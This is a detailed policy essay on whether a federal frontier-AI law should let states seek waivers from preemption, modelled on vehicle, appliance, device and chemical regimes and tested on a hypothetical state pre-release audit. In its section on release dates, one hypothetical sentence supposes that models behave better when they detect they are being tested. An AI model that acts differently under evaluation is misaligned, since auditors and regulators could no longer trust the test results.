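Adding a waiver to the July bill would take little drafting. Section 9(b), which bans state rules, begins "Except as provided in subsection (c)". Subsection (c) lists the laws that states may pass without seeking approval, so a waiver would need its own subsection. Section 9 currently ends with subsection (d), a definition.

An invented version might read:

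> (e) WAIVER. On application by a State, the Under Secretary shall waive subsection (b) for a requirement that the State has adopted, unless the Under Secretary finds that the requirement fails a test in this subsection.

The opening of section 9(b) would then refer to "subsections (c) and (e)". The new subsection would set out the tests, the deadline and any right of other states to copy the rule.

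Section 9(b) of the bill forbids a state to "adopt" or enforce a stricter rule. Read literally, this would prevent a state from passing the law for which it wanted a waiver. The new subsection should therefore say that a state may adopt a rule that takes effect only once the state has a waiver, as California did with its washing-machine limits.

The invented text gives the decision to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. This official would write the federal rules on safety plans and license the organizations that assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary would therefore have relevant expertise, but would also be judging whether a state may exceed rules that he or she had written. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so a member of the president's cabinet would choose who makes the decision.

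Granting waivers by regulation would require a public rulemaking for each one under section 3 of the bill and would expose them to the Congressional Review Act. The new subsection could instead call each waiver an order, but after the Senate's 2025 vote on California's waivers, that label might not protect it from the Act.

The bill already requires many audits, so a state would need to identify what its rule added. The July text requires large developers to have an auditor check that they follow their safety plans, but only very large ones must have an outside organization assess whether their precautions are adequate. A state might want to require that assessment of every large developer that offers a model to its residents. Section 9 as written would block this requirement. With a waiver, a developer that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need the assessment to operate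 in that state, while federal law would require only the compliance audit everywhere else.

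## What the waiver systems share, and what makes a waiver last

The four federal systems answer the basic questions about a waiver in very different ways.

| | Vehicles | Appliances | Medical devices | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | California | Any state | Any state or locality | Any state |
| Who decides | EPA Administrator | Secretary of Energy | FDA | EPA Administrator, who may not delegate |
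| Test | EPA must grant unless the state's finding that its rules are protective enough is arbitrary, it does not need them for compelling and extraordinary conditions, or companies lack time to comply | Unusual and compelling energy or water interests; no significant national burden; no loss of product types | Stricter than the federal rule, or needed for compelling local conditions; FDA adds a public-health test | Optional waiver: compelling conditions, sound science, no undue burden on commerce. Required waiver: a basis in peer-reviewed science, or an early enough start on the state's rule |
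| Burden of proof | Opponents | State on its interests; opponents on national burden and lost products | State | State, though the required waiver demands little |
| Deadline | None | Six months, extendable to a year; missing it has no consequence | None | Optional: 180 days. Required: 110 days, then automatic approval |
| Follow-on adoption | Yes, if the rules are identical | No | No | No |
| Record | More than 100 requests, one refused outright; EPA withdrew part of one waiver in 2019, and Congress cancelled three in 2025 | Two requests by 2012, both refused | Hearing aids: 16 of 22 jurisdictions won at least one exemption; FDA deleted them all in 2022 | No known application |

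### Burden of proof and the default

Opponents of a California car waiver have to show that the rule fails a test, and they rarely have. A state that wants an appliance waiver has to prove its own need, and neither of the two applicants satisfied the Department of Energy. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it was for California's limits on spark-plug maintenance. But the burden does not explain the hearing-aid exemptions, where the states had to prove their case and most still got at least part of what they asked for. Two appliance requests are also too few to establish a success rate, especially since states that expected to lose presumably never applied.

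Even a state with the advantage on the evidence can be blocked if the agency makes no decision. The law presumes that California's car rules qualify, but the state cannot enforce them until EPA acts, so an Administrator with a weak case for denial can block them by not deciding. Delay also keeps state rules out of force under the appliance and device laws. Only the required chemical waiver is approved automatically if the agency doesn't decide in time. No state is known to have requested one, so it is unclear how an agency would behave under that pressure.

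The record also suggests that waivers last longer when less depends on them. Some hearing-aid exemptions survived for four decades, probably because few people outside the state had a reason to challenge them. The statutory tests for California's car waivers have hardly changed since 1977, and the waivers were safe for decades, until the state used them to limit greenhouse gases and then to phase out new gasoline cars. Other states that adopted California's standards became its allies in court, but their adoption also gave oil refiners and politicians elsewhere more reason to fight the waivers. The drafting of a waiver law cannot prevent such opposition, but it can affect how easily the opponents win.

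### Six ways a waiver can fail

- Refusal. The Department of Energy refused Massachusetts a waiver for its furnace standard in 2010.
- Delay. California asked in January 2022 to limit oxides of nitrogen from truck engines, and EPA published its approval in January 2025, after the first model year had passed.
- Withdrawal by a later administration. In 2019 EPA took back part of a car waiver that it had granted in 2013.
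- Cancellation by Congress. Congress cancelled three of California's vehicle waivers in 2025.
- A court ruling. No court appears to have struck down one of California's vehicle waivers. The nearest case is the Supreme Court's tobacco decision of 2000, which ended the federal rules from which three states held exemptions.
- Lapse. The hearing-aid exemptions disappeared in 2022 because FDA replaced the federal rules they referred to.

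### Safeguards against refusal and delay

The best-tested safeguard against refusal is the Clean Air Act's provision that the official "shall" grant a waiver unless one of a few listed grounds applies. An official can still reinterpret a ground, as EPA did in 2008 when it refused the greenhouse-gas waiver. A drafter could prevent that particular move by specifying whether the agency reviews a single rule or the state's whole programme, and whether a danger that the rest of the country shares can count. An official determined to refuse would then look for another ambiguity. Narrow grounds also oblige the official to approve some rules that are lawful but unwise.

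The obvious remedy for delay is a deadline after which a waiver is approved automatically. A hostile official could still refuse on the last day. A hurried refusal may be poorly reasoned and so should be easier to overturn in court, but California waited almost three years for a ruling on its washing machine waiver and won only reconsideration by the agency. Congress could also set a deadline for the court and tell it to order the waiver if the agency's reasons are inadequate. However, a weak state rule might then take effect because the agency lacked staff or the judge ran out of time.

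### Safeguards against withdrawal

Congress could forbid withdrawal altogether, but then only Congress could correct a mistake, and officials might become more reluctant to grant waivers. A better clause would allow withdrawal only for listed reasons, such as a serious factual error, and make the agency prove them. A hostile administration could still stop defending the waiver in court. In 2025 EPA asked the Supreme Court to pause the fuel producers' case so that the agency could reconsider the waiver they were challenging. A careful statute would therefore give the state the right to defend its waiver and bar the agency from giving up the waiver in a settlement.

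A notice period is a milder safeguard. The existing laws mainly give manufacturers notice before a stricter rule begins. They get two years when another state copies a California car standard and at least three for an appliance rule. Section 209 gives neither states nor companies notice before a car waiver ends. If withdrawal required four years' notice, voters could elect a president who would reverse it before it took effect. But companies might stop investing as soon as they received the notice, so the rule could lose much of its effect well before it ended.

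Other clauses could protect people who have relied on a waiver. Courts already require an agency to consider such reliance when it changes policy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court stopped the government from ending a programme for young immigrants, partly because officials had not considered how people relied on it. But an agency can consider reliance and still decide that other concerns outweigh it, so a statute would have to go further, for instance by keeping the waiver in force for products already designed to meet the state's rule.

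The ships case shows a limit of that protection. Stone reports that most ships at the Port of Long Beach have complied by using barges that capture their exhaust rather than by plugging in. A shipping line has little reason to keep hiring a barge once the rule ends, so protecting equipment already in place would not help the barge operator, whose business depends on the rule continuing.

Under all four systems, the president can dismiss the official who decides on waivers. Congress could instead give the decision to a commission whose members serve long, staggered terms. The president would still fill vacancies, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for Congress to protect officials from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the single head of the federal consumer-finance agency from dismissal at will, and it has since cast doubt on similar protection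 for members of commissions. A commission would probably slow a policy change but not prevent it.

### Keeping a waiver out of the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act already exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. An AI statute could similarly exempt waivers from the Act, classify them as orders, and bar the agency from submitting them to Congress as rules.

Even a clearly worded exclusion from the Congressional Review Act might not protect a waiver. Legal Planet's *The Trump Administration Is Trying an End Run* (2025) quotes Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, acknowledging that Congress could not review California's waivers under the Act because they were not rules. Congress cancelled three of them anyway. If a signed resolution cancels a waiver that an earlier law excluded from review, a court might well hold that the later law prevails.

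An exclusion would still give the state a stronger case against the agency. Even without one, Judge Howell rejected the argument by EPA and two oil-industry groups in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that she could not review the June 2026 submissions. *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026) reports that she thought either reclassifying the waivers was a new EPA action that a court could review, or EPA's Administrator had mislabeled them in his reports to Congress.

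But she had power over EPA, not Congress, and both houses voted to cancel the ship and harbor-craft decisions despite her ruling.

The agency could also accept that a waiver might count as a rule and send it to Congress the day it is granted. The period for using the fast procedure would then start at once and normally end within the same administration. California's older waivers never had that protection. Prompt submission would protect waivers granted in a president's first three years fairly well, but it would do little for those granted in an outgoing administration's last months. The state would also lose the argument that the Act does not apply at all.

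A drafter could also limit the damage from a cancellation by exempting waivers from the Act's ban on reissuing a rule in "substantially the same" form. Congress could still cancel a waiver quickly, but a later official could grant a similar one without waiting for new legislation.

### Court rulings and changes in the federal rule

An agency can protect a waiver in court by making a finding on each criterion and answering the main objections. It can also give independent reasons for its decision, as EPA did in 2022 when it argued that California met the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test under either reading. These steps cannot protect a state rule that conflicts with another federal law, such as the fuel-economy act, or with the Constitution.

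For AI, the most likely constitutional challenge is under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a requirement that the government approve a model before its release as a restraint on speech, though they may allow it. As precautions, they suggest clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A state that wanted power to approve frontier models would need those features in its own law, even with a federal waiver.

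Congress could keep waivers from lapsing by letting them carry over when the agency replaces the federal rule, until the agency shows that the state's rule no longer passes the test. This would have helped the states with exemptions for hearing-aid labeling, but not with over-the-counter aids, because Congress itself had created a new ceiling for those with no exemptions. Carry-over can also leave companies with two rules that no longer fit together if the new federal rule uses different tests or definitions.

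### Why a later Congress can always repeal a waiver

Each Congress has the same constitutional power to legislate as the one before it, so none can make its own statute permanent. The Supreme Court wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature can repeal any act that an earlier one had the power to pass. A later Congress could therefore repeal a waiver law, including any clause that barred amending it.

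Drafters can make an accidental repeal less likely by borrowing a clause from the Administrative Procedure Act, which provides that later statutes change it only if they do so expressly. Judges would then hesitate to read a vaguely worded later act as ending the waiver power. Congress could also promise to compensate companies that had invested under a waiver. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after a new banking law broke promises that regulators had made to savings banks. The new law still took effect, however, and compensating companies would not restore the state's rule.

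In practice, the main obstacle to repeal is the need for 60 votes in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2025 bills against California's waiver power resembled proposals from the two previous Congresses, and the power is still in the Act. But the 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule that a majority of senators can change, and in 2025 the majority bypassed it.

### The case for easy reversal

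Many Republicans would object to these safeguards because they think a waiver should be easy to end. When Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a resolution against the 2009 waiver, his office's *Schmitt Leads Effort to Repeal California's Vehicle Emission Standards* (2026) repeated the complaint about California's reach beyond its borders. On this view, the president and Congress answer to the whole country and should be able to end one state's influence over a national market without proving that its rules fail a technical test.

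The voters also had some warning. Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* reports that Trump ordered an end to state waivers that limit sales of gasoline cars on his first day back in office. When California and other states challenged the 2025 resolutions, the government replied that "California lost a vote in Congress", according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

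This is a convincing argument for letting Congress end a waiver by ordinary legislation, because a national majority created California's privilege and can take it away. It is weaker when an agency withdraws a waiver on its own, because Congress set the tests for a waiver and a president who dislikes them can ask Congress to change them.

The argument for letting a new majority reverse a waiver is weaker for the Congressional Review Act, which makes a waiver much easier to cancel than to restore. A simple majority of senators can cancel a waiver, but if the ban on reissue applies, supporters will usually need 60 votes to restore it. Anyone who values reversal because it keeps policy in line with the latest election should also want the next majority to be able to restore the waiver.

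The democratic argument applies especially poorly to the ship and harbor-craft votes, because the Senate held them a month after voters had given Democrats control of both chambers. In Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026), Governor Newsom accuses Republicans of using their "final days in power" to help the oil industry. He has a point about the timing, but California benefited from similar timing when EPA granted it the car waiver after the 2024 election.

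Easy cancellation could also hurt states that have no interest in electric cars. Legal Planet's *Congress Lacks the Power to Overturn California's Car Waiver* (2025) warned that the precedent would put other federal permissions for states at risk, including the Medicaid waivers that many Republican-led states hold. If the objection is to one state's influence over a national market, Congress could let that state keep its own rule but limit other states' ability to adopt it. That would not satisfy every critic, since California is a large market by itself.

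### What Congress can delegate to an AI agency

No federal agency could set up a waiver system for AI on its own. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act did not let EPA push electricity generation from coal to other sources.

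Mark and Scher have no doubt that federal approval of AI models would fall under the doctrine, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They also find that no existing agency has suitable powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, can write technical standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict what companies release. Their analysis covers only model approval, but the same reasoning would apply to an agency that tried to build a waiver system from these existing powers.

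If Congress wrote an express waiver clause, the remaining dispute would be about its scope. Suppose the clause covered state "safety requirements" and an official used it to let a state license every frontier model before release. Developers could invoke the major questions doctrine and argue that Congress had never clearly authorized such a large step. The state would answer that the doctrine restrains agencies that claim power for themselves, while this official only removed an obstacle to the state's own power. That answer is good, but no court appears to have ruled on it. Congress could avoid the problem by listing the kinds of state rule that are eligible, such as audits, disclosures and approval before release.

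*Loper Bright* (2024) ended deference to agencies, so judges would decide for themselves what the waiver criteria mean. They can still find an agency's reading persuasive, and Mark and Scher list thorough consideration, sound reasoning and consistency over time among the qualities that make it so. EPA would have trouble showing consistency because it has reversed its position on California's "need".

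The end of judicial deference to agencies could help or hurt a state that holds a waiver. A court may reject a friendly agency's generous reading of a criterion. But once a court has settled what the criterion means, a hostile administration cannot withdraw waivers by announcing a new interpretation, the way EPA did in 2019. Congress can still expressly leave some questions to an official's judgment, as it did for the science behind an optional chemical waiver. A drafter who wants waivers to last should do this sparingly, because the next official will have the same discretion.

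The nondelegation doctrine is a smaller obstacle. It bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has required only that a statute give the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935, and in June 2025 it rejected another such challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Waiver criteria as specific as those in the Clean Air Act should pass easily. A clause that let an official waive preemption for any reason would be at more risk, and would also leave a state with little to argue in court if the official refused.

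## Whether a waiver would suit frontier AI

Few people have asked Congress to write a waiver into an AI law. Most writers who mention waivers or the Clean Air Act in the AI debate want something else. The one full proposal for a waiver would probably block almost every state rule on frontier models.

### Proposals so far

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) criticizes the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws partly because it had "no waiver process". Hung proposes a process modeled on Medicaid, in which a federal agency would set general procedures and states could depart from them provisionally to try safeguards against, for example, discrimination in hiring or bias in predictive policing. These safeguards govern how people use AI inside a state, which the July FRONTIER Act would mostly leave to the states anyway. Hung separately recommends a federal floor, citing section 110 of the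 Clean Air Act, under which states write plans for meeting national air-quality standards and may go beyond them.

Alvarez blurs the difference between a floor and a waiver. She describes the Clean Air Act as a model in which federal standards set a baseline and states may go further. That is broadly true for factories and power plants, but her example is California's car rules. For new cars, the act requires California to get a federal waiver for its own standards and forbids every other state to write its own. She mentions the waiver but not the restriction on other states. A legislator who agreed to a "Clean Air Act model" for AI based on her description might be surprised by how much power it gave federal officials.

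Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* focuses more on how presidents use waivers. Their officials can demand concessions when a state applies for a waiver or tries to renew one granted under a previous president. The Obama administration used renewals to encourage states to set up health-insurance exchanges that complied with the Affordable Care Act, and the Trump administration used the same process to let states depart from that law. Rubenstein does not expect a large program of federal-state cooperation on AI soon and does not design a waiver for one.

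Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, does design one. His draft bill, the UNITE-AI Act, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies design, train and distribute AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Any state could ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a waiver. The state would have to show that its law:

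- brings its residents benefits that justify any cost to AI development elsewhere;
- has minimal effects outside the state;
- takes a new approach to a problem that federal policy does not adequately address;
- expires within 18 months and includes a plan for measuring results;
- does not harm national security or American competitiveness.

NIST would take comments for about 30 days and should then decide within 90, though it could extend that deadline for good cause. If a state applied six months after the federal law passed and NIST published the application at once, the state's law could start around month 10 and would expire by month 28. A second waiver could add eight months at most, because no waiver could outlast the three-year ban. After that, state laws blocked by the ban would stay blocked unless Congress provided otherwise. The short terms would also increase the bargaining power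 that worries Rubenstein, since the state would have to go back to the Commerce Department for each renewal.

The criteria also fit badly with Frazier's reasons for the ban. He would preempt state rules on model development because no state can confine the effects of such rules within its borders. Yet a state would get a waiver only if it had largely confined those effects. If he is right that states cannot do this, hardly any rule on frontier models could qualify.

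The draft would also probably break the Supreme Court's rule that Congress cannot forbid state laws without regulating private conduct itself, because it would give NIST no power over developers. The Court applied that rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, and Rubenstein thinks the 2025 moratorium almost certainly broke it. Frazier's draft would let people sue over a preempted state law, which might count as a private right, but Rubenstein holds that such a right must be more than a by-product of the ban on states. Adding a waiver would not fix this. A waiver would be constitutionally safer in a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which regulates developers.

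### A pre-release audit under three tests

Suppose Congress passes a law that includes the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit and its ceiling on state audit rules, but doesn't require an outside audit before a model's release. A state legislature thinks a yearly audit could come too late, because a developer might release a dangerous model in February and not undergo an audit until December.

The state passes its own law (also invented) for large developers. Before such a developer first offers a new frontier model to the state's residents, it must give an independent auditor 30 days to test the model and the developer's precautions. The auditor sends the state a report, and the developer may then release the model whatever the report concludes. The law also forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, a safeguard copied from the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER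 Act.

**Vehicles.** The state would easily pass the first part of the car test, which requires it to have reasonably found its rules at least as protective as the federal ones. An opponent could argue that the wait keeps safer models off the market, or that giving outsiders access makes theft more likely, but would have to show that the state's contrary view had no rational basis. Under the lead-time test, if only a few firms could do the work, the official would probably postpone the rule's start date, as EPA often did with California's standards.

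The case would depend on whether the state needs its rules to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". If the official looked for a danger specific to the state, as EPA did in 2019, the audit would fail. EPA's whole-programme reading would help less than it helped California, because no state has an obvious AI equivalent of the smog in Los Angeles. New York could argue that its banks are unusually attractive targets for cyberattacks, and California could point to the laboratories within its borders. The outcome would probably depend on who was president. Opponents would carry the burden of proof, so a sympathetic official could probably grant the waiver and defend it in court, but a hostile one would have a respectable argument for refusing.

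The state would almost certainly lose under the test for appliance waivers. It would have to prove that its interests differed substantially from those of the country as a whole, but every state has the same interest in avoiding a catastrophe that could happen anywhere. It would also need cost figures to compare its audit with alternatives such as voluntary testing, and few exist for audits of this kind.

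Even if the state proved all that, developers could defeat the waiver by showing that the rule would significantly burden distribution nationwide. They would have good evidence, because a company that normally releases a model everywhere on the same day would have to delay the whole release or leave the state out. If the state still won, the three-year wait would make the waiver of little use.

**Chemicals.** The state's audit requirement would have its best chance under an AI version of the required waiver, which could apply while the federal agency was deciding what audits to require. The state would not have to show that it faced unusual danger, and the waiver would be approved automatically if the agency did not act within 120 days. The state would need peer-reviewed science to support its concern, which could be difficult because much of the evidence about the newest models comes from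 developers' own reports. It would also have to show that a 30-day wait did not unduly burden interstate commerce. The state would have a fair chance of getting the waiver, but the waiver would end when the agency published its evaluation.

Once the federal rule was final, the state would need the optional waiver. This requires "compelling conditions" but they need not be local or extraordinary, so the prospect of mass casualties should qualify. However, the official would have just decided that a yearly audit was enough. To grant the waiver, the official would have to accept that the state was addressing a real remaining risk, and could refuse even then. Unless new evidence had emerged, a refusal seems more likely than a grant.

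The main problem with these tests is their use of words such as "unusual" and "extraordinary". Those words make sense for smog or a water shortage, which some places suffer much more than others. In an AI statute, they would let an official refuse a state a waiver because other states face the same danger.

### One model for fifty states

A carmaker can build cars to California's standards for sale there, but Frazier points out that frontier developers do not conduct a separate training run for each state, because each run costs millions or even billions of dollars. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe model development as a national market with high fixed costs, low costs for each additional customer and much the same product everywhere. They cite an economic theory that a problem should be left to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the effects of its own decisions. A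 state that regulates model development does not meet the second condition, because most of the costs and benefits go to people elsewhere.

A developer can still treat one state differently by adding filters for users there or withholding the model, though it is uncertain how well this would work. On 12 June 2026 the federal government used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Location is easier to check online than nationality, so a company could probably restrict access by state more effectively than by nationality.

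But separate treatment would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. A cleaner car sold in Los Angeles makes the air there cleaner, but if a developer skips the audit and keeps its model out of the state, someone in another state can still use the model to design a pathogen that spreads across the country. The audit protects the state's residents only if the developer completes it before releasing the model anywhere. A waiver test that allows only minimal effects outside the state, like Frazier's, would therefore favor the rules that do least to prevent a catastrophe.

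Rules on training go further than audits because they change the model that everyone uses. If a state ordered developers to remove certain virology papers from their training data, researchers in the other forty-nine states would also get a model that was worse at answering questions about viruses, although their own legislatures had never asked for this.

The Constitution limits some state laws that burden trade between states, even when Congress has not legislated on the subject. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Frazier thinks the case does not protect state rules on AI training, because farmers could in theory raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else. Rubenstein puts more weight on the Court's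 concern with discrimination. He thinks a state law that treats local and out-of-state developers alike would not violate the principle against discrimination, though he acknowledges that courts may also ask whether the burden on trade is excessive.

A waiver would help a state whose AI rule burdens interstate commerce. Congress can authorize burdens that the Constitution would otherwise forbid, but courts expect the authorization to be unmistakably clear. A waiver that approved a named state's training rule could meet that standard more easily than a federal floor that merely left state law alone.

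### Release dates and secret evidence

EPA spent 19 months on California's request for Advanced Clean Cars II, and seven of those passed before it announced the request, according to dates in EPA (2024) and in a public comment by Lewis (2024). Frontier developers work on a much shorter schedule. According to Bullock, Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and a public model of the same class, Fable 5, was in use by 12 June, about two months later.

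A single waiver could cover future models if the state wrote its audit rule for any model above a certain computing threshold. Slow waiver decisions do more harm when a state wants to change its rule. If auditors discovered that models behaved better when they detected a test, the state might want to require a new testing method immediately, and 19 months would be too long to wait for another waiver. The statute could let a state update its methods under the existing waiver as long as the basic duty stayed the same, much as EPA sometimes confirms that an old waiver covers an amended car rule.

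Evidence is a harder problem. California, the carmakers and EPA could all measure tailpipe emissions, but federal testers may hold the best evidence on some dangers of frontier models. Bullock reports that a 2026 White House order called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. States would not normally see classified results.

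If the state had the burden of proof, the federal government could refuse a waiver for lack of evidence while holding that evidence itself. Putting the burden on the waiver's opponents would help, but a federal official might still cite classified findings that the state could not answer. Congress could let state officials with security clearances see the material, or forbid the agency to rely on anything it withheld from the state. Secrecy would matter much less for an audit of whether a company had followed its published plan, because the auditor could get most of the evidence from the company.

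### Rules that stack and rules that conflict

A developer can publish two safety plans, send the same incident report to three governments and hire more than one auditor. This costs money, but the developer can obey all the laws at once. Even pre-release audits can run at the same time, so ten states that each require a 30-day audit need not delay a release by 300 days.

For rules like these, a federal floor gives states what they need, and a waiver mainly adds delay and the risk of refusal. The states' equivalence clauses can reduce the duplication, and Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* notes that legislatures would not have to amend their laws when a suitable federal standard appeared.

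States' technical standards can conflict. One state might require every model to refuse requests to find flaws in software, because criminals could exploit the answers. Another might require developers to give hospitals' security staff that help. If developers had to build each behavior into the model, a single model could not satisfy both rules. A federal floor would not resolve the conflict, since neither rule is plainly stricter. Under a waiver system, an official could approve one rule and refuse the other. Congress could let other states adopt only an exact copy of the approved rule, as it did for cars, so developers never faced more than two standards.

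State bans on releasing a model are unlikely to conflict with one another, because a developer can obey them all by not releasing it. They are more likely to conflict with federal policy. Under the Senate draft that Stan described, the federal government could block unsafe models. If it chose not to block a model, the developer might argue that no state could ban the model either. If the federal standard were a floor, judges might have to settle that argument after a state's ban took effect, whereas a waiver would settle it beforehand.

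But an official would have a strong reason to refuse a waiver for a ban, because granting it would imply that the federal government had misjudged the model. A state that feared imminent harm would also need an answer within days, but the shortest deadline in the existing waiver laws is 110 days. Congress could instead approve a state's emergency power in advance, with limits on when the state could use it.

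A waiver is therefore most useful for technical standards and bans, while the three existing state laws mainly impose disclosure, reporting and audit duties, though that may change. Bullock expects states to pass more ambitious laws between 2027 and 2029 as models become more dangerous, and he considers the loss of those laws the most important drawback of the June draft's broad preemption. If Congress insists on a ceiling, a waiver would leave room for state rules that nobody can yet foresee.

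### One state's rules for the whole country

*No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that California's size lets its rules spread to the rest of the country. It quotes President Trump's prediction that, without a federal standard, "the most restrictive state will be the one that rules". *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* adds that states are not really laboratories for policy when one or two large ones impose their rules on companies everywhere. This objection is stronger for AI than for cars, because carmakers could sell different vehicles in California and Texas. If California made an AI developer audit its model before release, Texans would probably have to wait for the model too.

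A waiver partly addresses the objection, because California could not enforce its rule unless a federal official agreed. Texans, who cannot vote for California's legislature, can vote for the president whose administration would decide. That is less reassuring if an outgoing administration grants the waiver, as happened with the car quota in December 2024.

R Street's cost figures are less relevant to frontier developers. R Street cites an estimate that even a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, about a ninth of a typical startup's monthly budget. Rules that apply only to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue would not affect such a startup directly. R Street also wants Congress to adjust some duties to company size.

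Rubenstein sees advantages in one state's rules affecting others, because they can improve companies' practices nationwide, show which requirements an industry can tolerate, and lead companies to negotiate in Congress. If a state goes too far, Congress can overrule it. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a bill replacing such state rules with a far weaker federal one.

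That example supports a floor better than it supports a waiver. If Congress can respond so quickly to one bad law, it has less need for an official to screen every law in advance. But the Vermont case may be a poor guide to AI. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, experts broadly agreed that the food in question posed no additional risk. There is no such consensus about frontier models, and Congress has found it much harder to agree on a federal rule for them.

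Developers have also asked for a single framework. According to R Street, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom in a 2025 letter to let companies follow national and global guidelines instead of separate state requirements. The equivalence clauses grant part of that request. A single regulator might be harder to work under than developers hope. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both created uniform national rules, for slowing innovation.

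### Whether states have the capacity

Bullock doubts that states can supervise frontier developers well. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Developers also choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. He also thinks California has no realistic way to demand more from Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with the state's law by publishing a safety plan that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms.

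This is a good argument against relying on state laws alone, but a weaker one against a waiver, because a state with a waiver could use the existing federal system. In the audit example, the state could accept audits only from organizations that the Commerce Department had licensed. The FRONTIER Act would require those organizations to prove their independence from the AI industry, and they could lose their licenses if technological change made their methods obsolete. The state would then need only a fairly small office to receive the reports and act against companies that skipped the audit.

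Applying for the waiver also takes resources. The application in Frazier's draft has ten parts, including an analysis of alternatives and a commitment to study the law's effects. California could probably manage that, but a small state might need the federal grants that the draft would allow.

Federal capacity helps little if the government in power does not want to use it. Bullock favors a federal regime but notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. State laws have also been much easier to pass than federal ones. A state with a modest staff might therefore achieve more than a reluctant federal department, but that department would probably decide whether the state got a waiver.

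### Which state would be California

Congress chose California in 1967 by setting a cutoff date, and it could set one for AI too. If only states with a frontier AI law in force by mid-2026 could apply, California alone would qualify. If the law only had to be passed by the end of 2026, New York and Illinois would qualify too. If Congress also excluded states that required only disclosure and reporting, much as it excluded states with only crankcase rules in 1967, only Illinois would qualify.

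California has the best claim to a waiver based on experience. Its law took effect first, and Bullock notes that most of the relevant frontier-company employees live there. But R Street's complaint is about California in particular, and a bill that reserved the waiver for California would lose Republican votes it needs in the Senate. A process open to all states would let Utah apply on the same terms and avoid the equal-sovereignty argument that Ohio made against California's car-emissions waiver.

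The size of the state would still matter. A developer that disliked Vermont's audit could stop offering its models there, and the rule would then protect almost nobody, but the developer could hardly leave a market as large as California. A small state would probably need several others to adopt the same rule before developers would comply rather than withdraw.

Once a large state had its waiver, adoption by other states would add less protection than it does for cars. Each state that copied California's car standards put more clean cars on its own roads. A pre-release audit for California would examine the same model that people use everywhere, so most of the safety benefit would come from the first state. Later states would mainly strengthen enforcement, since more attorneys general could sue and a developer would have a larger market to lose. If they had to copy the rule exactly, one audit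 could satisfy them all. Frazier's draft would discourage such copying, because under it NIST is not to approve a law that merely duplicates efforts elsewhere.

An AI waiver would also draw more opposition as more states followed it. When EPA sent four California waivers to Congress in June 2026, it complained that they had national effects and gave California and the states that followed it the force of federal law, according to DieselNet's *US EPA sends four California waivers to Congress for potential repeal*. Opponents of an AI waiver could make the same complaint about the first one granted, even before other states followed it.
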